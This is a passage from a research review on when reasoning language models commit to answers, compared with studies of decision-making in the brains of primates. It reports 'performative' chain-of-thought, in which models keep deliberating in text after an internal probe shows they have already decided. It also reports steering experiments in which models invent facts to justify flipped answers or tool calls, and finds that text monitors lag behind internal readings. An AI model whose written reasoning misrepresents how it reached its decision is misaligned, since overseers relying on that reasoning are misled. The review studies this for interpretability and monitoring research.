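The largest difference from the rat experiment is what the researchers altered. Clicks come from outside the animal, at times that do not depend on what it has already concluded, whereas the numbers in a chain of thought are the model's own working. Corrupting those numbers shows how far the answer depends on the written record, not whether new information could change it. A model that had settled on an answer might keep it when given a new argument against it, yet change it when a figure in its working is altered. A closer equivalent would insert a relevant fact from outside at a randomly chosen sentence, then compare the effect of insertions before and after the boundary.

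### Detecting the boundary during a run

Forcing an answer after every sentence is too slow for monitoring a model as it works, so Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognise the boundary from internal activity. At the end of each sentence, the probe judged whether the model had no clear answer, a temporary answer or its final one. The researchers took the labels for training from their forced answers, so any bias in that method carries over to the probe. The results below are for problems from the same mathematics set that they had used for training, but which the probe had not seen:

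| Model | Exactly at the boundary | Too early | Never | Median delay, as a share of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 6% | 0% | 9% |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 15% | 16% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% | 2% | 0% | 19% |

The paper also gives detection rates of 92%, 62% and 98% for the three models, and describes a detection as a reading no more than two sentences after the boundary. But for each model the detections, early readings and misses add up to roughly 100%, with no separate share for late readings. Given the delays in the table, the detection rates appear to include readings that came much later. The probes can usually detect that a model has passed the boundary, but they are poor at identifying when.

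The readings are good enough for stopping reasoning early. With gpt-oss-20b on the same mathematics set, stopping at the first positive reading saved 39% of the reasoning tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy of full reasoning. Waiting for five positive readings in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. The readings would be less useful for intervening before commitment, since most of the warnings came afterwards.

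The probes worked fairly well on the other three benchmarks without further training. However, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear readout to recover δ from the model's internal activity, and it worked much less well on a new prompt format. Its estimates correlated with the true values at about 0.95 with the prompt format used in training, but only about 0.4 with the new one. A detector that works in one setting may therefore need to be retrained and checked in another.

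### Supplying outside evidence at a chosen time

Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, came closer to the rat experiment by using *diffusion language models*. These models start with a response made up of blank positions and fill them in over a series of steps, beginning with the ones they are most confident about. The final answer can therefore appear before the reasoning meant to support it. In the standard procedure, the model cannot change a token once it has written it.

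Liao and Li reserved a space in the response for evidence and filled it at a chosen step. They gave two models, Dream and LLaDA, 50 multiple-choice arithmetic problems, each with a wrong suggested answer. They filled the space with a correct intermediate result, a false one that supported the suggested answer, or a message that no evidence was available. The runs on a given problem were identical until that step, so any later difference came from what was inserted.

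The table shows how often the answer was still blank when the evidence arrived, and how much correct evidence raised accuracy compared with none:

| Arrival step, out of 32 | Dream: still blank | Dream: gain in points | LLaDA: still blank | LLaDA: gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | +36 | 22% | −2 |
| 4 | 66% | +18 | 20% | −2 |
| 8 | 66% | +22 | 12% | −2 |
| 12 | 58% | +24 | 12% | −2 |
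| 16 | 42% | +10 | 10% | −2 |
| 20 | 16% | 0 | 8% | 0 |

In 395 of the 600 cases, the model had written its answer before the evidence arrived, and the evidence never changed it. The procedure guarantees this result because the model cannot change a token it has already written, even though the result resembles the sharp cut-off in the rats.

In the more informative cases, where the answer was still blank, correct evidence raised Dream's accuracy by 34 points but lowered LLaDA's by 12, though the LLaDA figure comes from only 42 cases. LLaDA had often stopped benefiting from evidence before it wrote an answer.

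LLaDA could use the evidence when its earlier reasoning was erased. When Liao and Li erased both the reasoning and the answer at step 24 and let the model fill them in again, it was right on 56% of problems with correct evidence and 22% without any evidence. When they erased only the answer, it was right on just 16% with late correct evidence. The reasoning it had already written was leading it back to its earlier decision.

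The same pattern appeared in a larger test with 150 general-knowledge questions and a third model, iLLaDA. The evidence arrived at step 20, after all the models had written their answers. Average accuracy with correct evidence was 41% if nothing was erased, 56% if only the answer was erased and 97% if the reasoning was erased too. False evidence had a similar effect. When the answer and reasoning were both erased, the models chose the planted wrong answer 90% of the time.

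When the models had to write short answers instead of choosing from a list, erasing the reasoning as well as the answer raised accuracy by 46 points for LLaDA and 63 for iLLaDA, but only 1 for Dream. Dream already used the evidence well when only its answer was erased.

Liao and Li controlled when outside evidence arrived, as the rat experiments did, but they dated commitment by when the answer appeared in the text. The LLaDA results show that commitment can come earlier. A full counterpart to the rat test would require inferring the moment of commitment from a model's internal activity and delivering evidence at random times before and after it. Ordinary reasoning models would suit this experiment because a researcher can pause one after any sentence, insert a new fact and let it continue.

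## Whether reasoning models decide before or while they write

Until someone runs that experiment, most evidence about when reasoning models decide comes from comparing the answer a model favors internally with what its text has revealed so far. If an observer can read the final answer from internal activity long before the text indicates it, the reasoning that follows may have little effect on it. If the answer becomes readable in both at about the same time, the model is more likely to be working it out as it writes.

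### Internal preference and visible text

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions from two tests. MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of the MMLU exam, covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, which usually take several steps of reasoning.

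The researchers used a probe, forced answering and a *monitor* to predict the model's final answer from each point in its chain of thought. The monitor, a separate language model, was given only the text up to that point. It predicted the final answer, or replied "N/A" if the text did not yet favour one.

Averaged over all positions in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, an ordinary probe, which reads the activity at a single token, predicted the final answer 31.9% of the time, barely better than the 28.2% for a probe trained on random labels. Boppana and colleagues therefore used an *attention probe*, which takes a weighted average of the activity at all the tokens so far and learns which tokens to weight most. It predicted the answer 88.0% of the time. Information about the answer is apparently concentrated at certain tokens, so a single-token probe placed partway through a trace can easily miss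 it.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. To quantify the difference, the researchers compared how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace:

| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
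| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 50% to 95% over a trace while the monitor's rises from 5% to 95%. The monitor's accuracy rises by 0.90 and the probe's by 0.45, so the gap is about 0.45, which was the probe's lead at the start. A gap near 0 means the two improved at the same rate.

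Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the model is already confident but keeps writing as though the question were open. When DeepSeek-R1 explained the term "New World Order", for example, the probe gave one option a probability of over 90% from the start, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another example, about the output of a line of Python, the model first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 it identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's reading changed.

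The gap is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers told the monitor to answer "N/A" rather than guess too early, whereas the probe always had to guess. This can't explain why the gap nearly vanished for DeepSeek-R1 on the harder test, where the monitor had the same instructions. The probe's lower accuracy on that test (68%, because it was trained only on MMLU) probably doesn't explain it either, since forced answering needs no training and gave almost the same result. The contrast between easy and hard questions is therefore fairly secure for DeepSeek-R1. For gpt-oss-120b, about half of the gap remained on the hard questions.

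### Model size, backtracking and stopping early

If easy questions produce more performative reasoning, smaller models should produce less of it on the same questions, because those questions are harder for them. Boppana and colleagues tested four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. For the models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy followed similar, flatter curves that rose late, while the probe could read the full DeepSeek-R1's answer almost at once. The gap between probe and monitor was also smaller in the smaller models, particularly early on. However, these models differ from DeepSeek-R1 in more than size, because they were trained on its output and started from a different base model.

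The researchers also asked whether moments such as "wait, that's wrong" are part of the performance. They had a language model mark every step where the text backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces contained 2.0 such moments per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the other traces. The figures for gpt-oss-120b were 5.3 and 9.6.

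Backtracking is therefore about half as common when the model is confident throughout. This is a weaker result than the abstract's claim that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The moments also did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's reading. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed with the size of the window. A "wait" in the text is some evidence that the model is unsure, but it does not reliably show when the model's preference changes.

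The probe's confidence was accurate enough to be used to decide when to stop reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, stopping once the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder test, stopping at 80% confidence cut token use by half and also kept 97% of the original accuracy. This shows that some of the reasoning on GPQA-Diamond was unnecessary too, even though the text and the internal preference developed together.

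### Answers readable before any reasoning

On the easy questions, the preference was present almost from the first token. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for it even earlier, at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the model begins to reason. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none trained specifically to reason at length, on four kinds of yes-or-no question.

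Their probe is a direction in the space of the model's activity:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

Here μ_yes is the average activity at the colon over training runs that ended in "yes", and μ_no is the average over those that ended in "no". The closer a new run's activity points to w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". They measured its success by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" run scores higher than a random "no" run, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, show when this works:

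| Task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot an anachronism | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judge whether an action is acceptable | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Deduce the order of some objects | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

Before reasoning began, the probe could read the answer almost perfectly where reasoning hardly helped. It did worst where reasoning helped most, and its AUC on the deduction task was only 0.69 to 0.78 in the other four models.

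Cox and colleagues then *steered* the models by adding a multiple of w to the activity at every token after the colon. This often flipped a correct answer, and more often than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction did. An earlier abstract, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reported flips in over 50% of cases, but the revised paper gives no overall rate. Some steered models invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others gave correct premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow.

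The steering continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have flipped some answers directly. The invented facts appear in the reasoning, which is evidence that w does more than change the answer directly. But the experiment doesn't establish that the models' unsteered answers came from a decision at the colon.

Another test in the same paper suggests that the early answers were preferences that contrary reasoning could still change, not commitments. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots, models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so they could usually reach the same answer without it. But when the researchers substituted reasoning that contained a mistake, models changed 52% to 78% of their answers about anachronisms, the task on which the probe was close to perfect.

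Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, reproduced a related failure in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that can answer with or without extended reasoning. The model had to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Extended reasoning helped very little. It seemed to help in a first version of the experiment only because a length limit cut off many responses before they reached an answer.

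Jo also examined 22 runs with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's internal activity. Given activity from just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle answered "walk" in 68% of runs, compared with 17% for activity from unrelated prompts. But it also answered "walk" in five of the six runs that ended with "drive", so its answers did not predict the recommendation. Jo suggests that walking was a default which long reasoning occasionally overrode. The study is small and covers only one question, and the oracle was sensitive to how it was asked. In a check on activity that included the recommendation itself, it gave the right answer in 2 of 16 runs when asked an open question and in 11 when asked to choose between "walk" and "drive". The behaviour is well established, but the internal evidence adds little to that of Cox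 and colleagues.

### A decision that appears only at the end

The strongest evidence for a late decision comes from a task in which the model can stay silent. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak, for instance to correct a factual error. Speaking was the right choice about 13% of the time.

Without reasoning, the model spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, that rate fell to 23%, but the model missed 58% of the moments when it should have spoken. It evidently could not make a useful decision without writing first.

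The internal readings are consistent with this. Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, about the same as the 0.631 for a classifier given only the words of the conversation. The AUC was still between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but was 0.976 at the end.

Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to give its decision immediately. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted that version's decisions with an AUC of 0.997, so this type of probe can detect an early decision when there is one. Before the reasoning model wrote anything, a probe could identify about half the time which of five kinds of problem the conversation contained. This information faded as the model reasoned. The model seems to have recognised the situation before deciding what to do about it.

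The flat stretch in the middle is harder to interpret than the low reading at the start. Mendi and Bent used single-token probes, the kind that failed partway through DeepSeek-R1's traces. Their behavioural test also shows that the first half of the reasoning mattered. When they forced a decision after the first half, the model's choices were closer to those it made with full reasoning than when they gave it filler text of the same length instead. The first half may have supplied material for a later decision, or a preference may have been forming in a way the probe could not detect.

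The early reading also depends on the form of the conversation. The main results come from conversations shortened to three lines. In full conversations, the probe found a modest signal before the reasoning began, and the words alone did not explain it. The decision was still much more readable at the end.

### Commitment and text across nine models

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared internal activity and text more broadly, using nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and seven sets of reasoning problems. The researchers read the activity with the *logit lens*, which converts a model's activity at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next token. They counted a model as committed when the correct answer's probability exceeded 0.3, and checked whether the text had mentioned that answer yet. On average, the two measures agreed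 on 61.9% of steps.

Suppose a trace has ten steps and the text first gives the answer at step 10. If the internal probability crosses 0.3 at step 4, it disagrees with the text at steps 4 to 9, so the two agree on 40% of steps. If it crosses at step 10, they agree on 100%.

Of 168,302 detected mismatches, 58.0% were cases where the internal probability barely changed while the text continued. Li and colleagues interpret these as steps written after the model had settled on its answer. Much of the text at these steps was unnecessary for the answer, since replacing it left accuracy essentially unchanged and cutting the reasoning off there did less harm than cutting it off at a random step.

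The 61.9% is a less reliable measure of early commitment. It tracks the correct answer rather than the one the model will give, so it can't detect commitment to a wrong answer. It also counts a text as having reached the correct answer if the text lists that answer among several possibilities. On the MMLU-Pro test, four models had agreement of about 90% and the other five had 13% to 25%. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 were in the high group, but the 14-billion version was in the low one. This split looks more like an effect of how the measure treats each model's answer format than a difference in how the models reason.

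### Why the results differ

The most important difference between these cases is probably whether the model can answer without writing out its reasoning first. DeepSeek-R1 can recall many MMLU answers immediately, and Gemma 2 9B can spot an anachronism as well without reasoning as with it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B could not judge when to speak, and its decision was hard to read until late. Much of the disagreement disappears if a model forms a preference as soon as it has what it needs, which may be before it starts writing or when it has nearly finished.

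Li and colleagues' results fit this account only partly. Averaged over the nine models, agreement was 78% on GPQA-Diamond, in line with the small gap for DeepSeek-R1, but only 27% on ProsQA, a planning task on which reasoning helps a lot. Across tasks and models, agreement tended to be lower where reasoning helped more, but this correlation depended heavily on ProsQA. A model might solve such a problem early in its reasoning and then write out the solution at length, so reasoning can be necessary even when most of the text comes after the decision.

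Training also affects when a model's decision can be read. Mendi and Bent gave two versions of Qwen3-8B the same task, and training one to answer directly was enough to make its decision readable at the prompt. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, the probe was much weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even on that task. They suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they write. But training a model to reason does not rule out an early decision. The MMLU results come from reasoning models, and Esakkiraja, Rajeswar and colleagues (2026) could sometimes decode a reasoning model's decision to call a tool before it had written anything.

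Finally, a probe's position affects what it can detect. A probe at the end of the prompt can detect only a preference that exists before the model starts writing. A probe partway through the writing may miss a preference stored at earlier tokens, and one at the very end may detect the answer only because the model is about to write it.

### A word about to be written

The main objection to using probes to determine when a model decides is that they may detect an answer the model is only about to mention. A model that weighs several candidates has to write their names, and just before it writes a name, its activity must contain the information needed to produce it. If that name is also the final answer, a probe will find the answer whether or not the model has decided on it.

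Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, demonstrated this on invented puzzles with several candidate answers, one of them correct. The model Qwen3.5-4B wrote out its reasoning, then its answer. Sixteen tokens before the model first named its answer in the conclusion, a probe identified that answer 18.2% of the time, which is chance. The probe's accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before the name and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. If the probe had been reading a lasting decision, its accuracy should not have dropped immediately after the model named the answer.

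To separate the two signals, Han and colleagues looked at moments when the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate the model would name and another to predict its final answer, both from the same activity:

| Model | Next candidate named (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
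| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The probes predicted what the model was about to write far better than what it would conclude. For Qwen3.5-4B, this held at every layer tested from the 20th to the 32nd (the last), so it was not confined to the layer that directly produces the next token. When the researchers shuffled the training labels or took activity from random points in the text, accuracy fell to around chance.

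A failure to read the final answer could also mean that the probe was too weak, so Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the correct answer to the model's activity. In Qwen3.5-4B, adding the signal at a thirtieth of its full strength raised the probe's accuracy from 22.1% to 24.9%. The probe could therefore detect a faint signal of that form, but the model might represent its eventual answer in another form. The test also covers only the 353 of roughly 1,000 runs in which the model named a wrong candidate first and ended with the correct answer.

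The pattern reversed in another setting. Han and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason at length about MMLU questions and used attention probes like those of Boppana and colleagues. Compared with a baseline of always guessing the most common letter, the probe for the next option was 23 percentage points more accurate, and the probe for the final answer was 63 points more accurate. The final-answer probe was already 40 points above the baseline before the text had referred to any option. On questions the model got wrong, this probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%, so it was detecting the model's preference and not simply solving the question.

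Han and colleagues could not establish why the two settings differ, because the model, task, type of probe and choice of moments all changed together. They tried to vary the model and task separately, but their probes for the next candidate failed to train properly on the puzzles. The reversal still shows that upcoming words can't explain every early reading. It also adds to the evidence that the task matters, since Mendi and Bent studied the same model, Qwen3-8B, and could not read its decision to speak until late, although the two teams used different probes.

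### Which results survive the objection

Cox and colleagues' finding is largely secure because their probe read the model's activity before the reasoning began, when the next words would normally start an argument and the answer was still some way off. Boppana and colleagues' early MMLU readings are also fairly secure. Forced answering showed the same preference without a trained probe, and the Qwen3-8B experiment showed an early answer on similar questions before any option appeared in the text.

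Changes in a probe's reading partway through a trace are more doubtful evidence of what the model has decided. When a model turns from option B to option C, the reading may move towards C only because the model is about to discuss it. This might be one reason Boppana and colleagues found no consistent timing between backtracking and shifts in the probe's reading. Scalena and colleagues identify their commitment boundary from forced answers, so the objection applies less to the boundary than to the probes they trained to detect it.

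Li and colleagues' measure uses the logit lens, which gives the probability of the next token, so a brief rise in the correct answer's probability could occur because the model is about to mention that answer. An upcoming mention could not easily explain a probability that stays high for many steps while the text never names the answer.

The 0.976 reading in *Why2Speak* is the result most open to question. The probe took this last reading right after the reasoning ended, where the model gives its decision, and by then the text may already have stated the verdict. This problem doesn't affect the low readings from before the reasoning, which are still evidence that the model had not decided at the prompt. How late it decided remains unknown. To find out, researchers could apply attention probes between the three-quarter mark and the first sentence that states a verdict.

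## Changing the decision by intervention

The activity that a probe reads may play no part in the choice, even when no upcoming word can explain the reading. Activity can predict a choice because it helps produce that choice, because it reflects a decision made elsewhere, or because something else influences both the activity and the choice. Intervening on the activity can help distinguish these cases. Neuroscientists have done this in LIP, and their results are a reason to be cautious about reading decisions from a network.

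### Silencing LIP

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared LIP with MT, the upstream area that carries the momentary evidence about motion. They first measured how well single neurons predicted a monkey's choice apart from any effect of the stimulus, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIP neurons averaged 0.70 and MT neurons 0.54, so LIP looked like the better area to monitor.

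The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. Silencing MT cut the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP in 21 sessions cut it by 3.7%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. It also did not bias the monkeys' choices. The integration kernel kept its shape, so the monkeys had not switched to a leakier strategy with the same accuracy.

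The drug had clearly worked. Electrodes beside the injection site showed that the neurons had stopped firing. In a second task, where the monkeys could look towards either of two remembered targets, silencing LIP made them choose the target on the affected side less often and made their eye movements to that side less accurate.

### Compensation

Katz and colleagues looked for signs that other areas had taken over from LIP and found none. Performance did not change over a session or from one session to the next. Placing both targets on the affected side, so that the monkey had to rely more on the silenced hemisphere, made no clear difference.

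Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex and tracked the effect trial by trial. Two of their monkeys judged moving dots and two judged which of two flashes came first. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four chose the affected side less often than before. In sessions with a clear early bias, the monkeys initially answered about 60% of trials correctly when the answer was the affected side and 80% to 100% when it was the other side. This difference faded gradually and had almost disappeared by the 500th trial, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also shrank from session to session.

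Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiments silenced too few of the relevant neurons, which would have made the effect weaker and the compensation faster. This makes it likely that LIP influences the choice. But the consistent effect was a bias towards one side, and the effects on sensitivity varied between animals, so it doesn't establish that LIP adds up the evidence. The researchers point out that a bias is expected, because the intact LIP in the other hemisphere represents the evidence for both options.

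Compensation can also happen within a single trial. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used light to suppress small clusters of neurons in MT, an area with a well-established role in decisions about motion direction. Strong suppression shifted choices away from the direction those neurons preferred. But the effect weakened over tens of minutes and was largely absent when the motion and the suppression lasted longer than 350 milliseconds.

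An artificial network with fixed weights can't relearn a task over several hundred trials as the monkeys did. It may still compensate for an intervention within a run if it holds the same information at other tokens or layers, or can reread it in its own text. An intervention that fails to change the network's decision is therefore as hard to interpret as one that fails in LIP.

Researchers can sometimes show more directly that a readable signal does not drive the choice. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) recorded voltage fluctuations in two visual areas. These fluctuations reflect both the input an area receives and its own firing, and in two frequency bands they predicted the choice slightly better than chance. After the researchers silenced the local neurons, the choice-related signal at 70 to 150 Hz disappeared, but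 the one at 30 to 70 Hz barely weakened (from 0.526 to 0.521). The silenced neurons could no longer pass on the information in this remaining signal, so it was probably input from elsewhere. The loss of the faster signal is weaker evidence that it did contribute to the choice, because silencing would remove any signal that tracked local firing, whether or not that firing affected the choice.

### Silencing the superior colliculus

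An intervention is more informative when it changes behaviour in a specific way that a theory predicted. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* proposes that the superior colliculus applies the bound to the evidence accumulating in LIP. If so, silencing the colliculus on one side of the brain should act like raising the bound for one of the two choices.

The drift-diffusion model shows what this would look like. With both bounds at 10 and a drift of 0.1, as in the earlier example, a monkey answers "left" on 88% of leftward trials and 12% of rightward ones. Raising only the left bound to 13.2 lowers these figures to 87% and 6%. The monkey now favours the right overall, but the difference between the two kinds of trial grows from 76 to 81 percentage points, so its choices follow the evidence more closely. It should also take longer to answer "left".

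The researchers found all three effects. The monkeys chose the affected side less often, took longer to choose it, and became more sensitive to the motion. A bias or a slower eye movement alone would not have made them more sensitive. Decisions for the affected side took 0.18 seconds longer, while eye movements to that side started only about 0.05 seconds later in a simpler task. In the fitted model, the bound for that side rose by 31.9% after muscimol and by 6.6% after an injection of salt water.

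Activity in LIP also kept building for longer while the colliculus was silenced. It reached an average of 26.4 spikes per second before the response, up from 20.6, as expected if the impaired bound lay downstream of LIP. Changing the bound alone did not fully explain the choices, and the model also needed a constant push away from the affected side to fit them. Interventions often affect more than one part of a decision. *The subthalamic nucleus contributes causally to perceptual decision-making in monkeys* (Rogers, Gold and Ding, 2024) found that electrically stimulating this deep brain structure altered both the bounds and the accumulation of evidence.

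### The belief–action gap

Okcu and colleagues studied how well their grid-world agent's moves matched its internal representations. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, seemed to settle on its moves gradually. It had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. At each step it received the whole grid as text and was told whether it held the key, but it had no record of earlier moves. It reasoned before moving left, right, up or down.

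The researchers estimated the agent's beliefs by training probes to read its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To estimate how much it valued each state, they used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from an agent's choices to the values that would best explain them. The *belief–action gap* is the value the agent gives up by making its actual move instead of the move that looks best given its decoded beliefs:

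R = max V(a) − V(actual move), where V(a) = Σ q(s) · g(s, a)

Here q(s) is the decoded probability that the agent is in state s, and g(s, a) is the estimated value of the state that move a leads to from s. In an example the researchers constructed, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning to 0.268 after full reasoning. The decoded beliefs became less precise over the same interval. On states the probes had not seen in training, the most probable decoded position was within one square of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after it. More precise beliefs about the grid therefore do not explain why the agent's moves became more consistent with those beliefs.

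Both changes need careful interpretation. The probes read only the last three tokens before or after the reasoning. The grid was still in the prompt, so the agent may have kept access to information that was no longer readable at those tokens. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions. The values fitted before reasoning predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves in new states, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four moves, while those fitted after reasoning predicted 45.2%. Moves tend to look more consistent with values that fit them better, so the better fit may account for part of the fall in the gap. But moves that follow stable values are also easier to fit.

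The agent's answers are simpler evidence that it did not always use what it knew. In three cases, it walked into a wall but correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. The researchers also asked it six questions about the grid throughout its reasoning for 46 decisions. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of the six answers switching between right and wrong.

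### When the preferred move settled

Okcu and colleagues forced a move at up to 80 points in each chain of thought and defined commitment as the point where the preferred move last changed. The median commitment point was 0.49 of the way through the reasoning. A stricter definition, the point after which the probability of the eventual move stayed above 0.8, would have put the median at 0.65.

In 753 of the 1,276 decisions, the researchers could also identify where in the text the model committed to a move. The internal preference settled before that point in almost all of them, by a median of 523 tokens. But the researchers counted a sentence as a commitment only if it stated the eventual move as a conclusion and no later sentence mentioned a different one. If the model reached a conclusion and then briefly checked an alternative, this rule would date the commitment late, so the text may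 often have revealed the decision sooner than the 523-token lead suggests.

### Changing the text and changing the activity

To find out what controlled the move, Okcu and colleagues first gave the model the prompt from one decision and part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. When forced to answer, the model assigned an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the borrowed reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move originally made with the prompt. The borrowed text probably described the agent's situation in the other decision as well as arguing for a move, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the argument.

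A second test added one sentence, in which the model appeared to recheck the grid and conclude that its second-choice move was correct. How often the model switched to that move depended on the probability it had been giving to its eventual move:

| Probability of the eventual move | Switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or higher | 62.5% |

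A neutral sentence that named no move changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases. At probabilities above 0.9, the model would later have switched without intervention only 8.9% of the time, so most of the preferences in the last row had probably settled by the researchers' definition. They could still often be reversed, so they were not commitments in the stricter sense that further input no longer matters.

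The inserted sentence was an assertion, though, and the model had to answer immediately after reading it, so it may just have repeated the last move named. Letting it continue reasoning would show whether it accepted the claim or checked the grid and rejected it. Another useful control would be a sentence that names the second-choice move without recommending it.

Okcu and colleagues then changed the model's activity over the last 12 tokens of reasoning before the forced answer. From this activity, a probe could predict how strongly the model favoured one move over the others (a correlation of 0.77, against 0.64 for a baseline based on the length of the reasoning). The edits had much less effect than the inserted sentence:

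| Change to the activity | Any change of move | Change to the intended move |
|---|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with the intended move | not given | 3.6% |
| Add an equally large random direction | not given | 3.6% |
| Replace a small part of the activity with that from another decision | not given | 0% |
| Replace all the activity in the window | 25.0% | 20.8% |
| Skip one component of one layer | up to 29.2% | no intended move |

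The steering direction did no better than a random direction, but replacing the whole window was more successful. About five in six of the changed moves matched the intended one. With three alternatives to the original move, only about a third would be expected to match if the replacement had merely disrupted the model. The window therefore carries some information that influences which move the model makes.

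The failures show that editing activity where a preference is easy to read may be a poor way to control it, but not that the model ignores that activity. The probe measured how decided the model was, whereas the edits tried to change which move it favoured, and the model may represent these differently. The edits also left all the earlier tokens intact, so the model could have recovered its original preference from them. The method itself may also have been at fault, because the researchers had no steering direction known to work in this model. Katz and colleagues, by contrast, could use the second task to show that their drug affected behaviour.

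### Steering the decision to call a tool

Steering worked much better in *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether a reasoning model will call an external tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. In Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 before the model had written any reasoning. Its accuracy fell early in the reasoning and recovered by the end.

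Like Cox and colleagues, the researchers steered with the difference between two averages, in this case the model's activity before tool calls and before other responses. They pushed the model towards a call in some runs and away from one in others. According to their abstract, this flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the requests. The detailed results range from 11% to 79% at the strongest setting and go as low as 3% at weaker ones. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

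After steering, the model's reasoning often justified the new decision. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, the model normally explained that it couldn't play the song. When steered, it justified setting the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on 161 cases where steering had produced a tool call. In 108 of these the model invented supporting facts or intentions, and in 48 it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it. They also agreed on 88 cases where steering had instead prevented a tool call, and in 61 of these the model hesitated at length or wavered between the options.

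It would be easy to conclude that the reasoning was only a justification for a decision already made, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The researchers applied the vector while the model read the prompt and throughout its response, so it could have changed the reasoning first and the decision through it. The results for Qwen3-4B with its reasoning switched off are consistent with that possibility:

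| Requests and direction of steering | Flipped with reasoning | Flipped without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| When2Call, away from a call | 49% | 18% |
| When2Call, towards a call | 62% | 29% |
| BFCL, away from a call | 26% | 20% |
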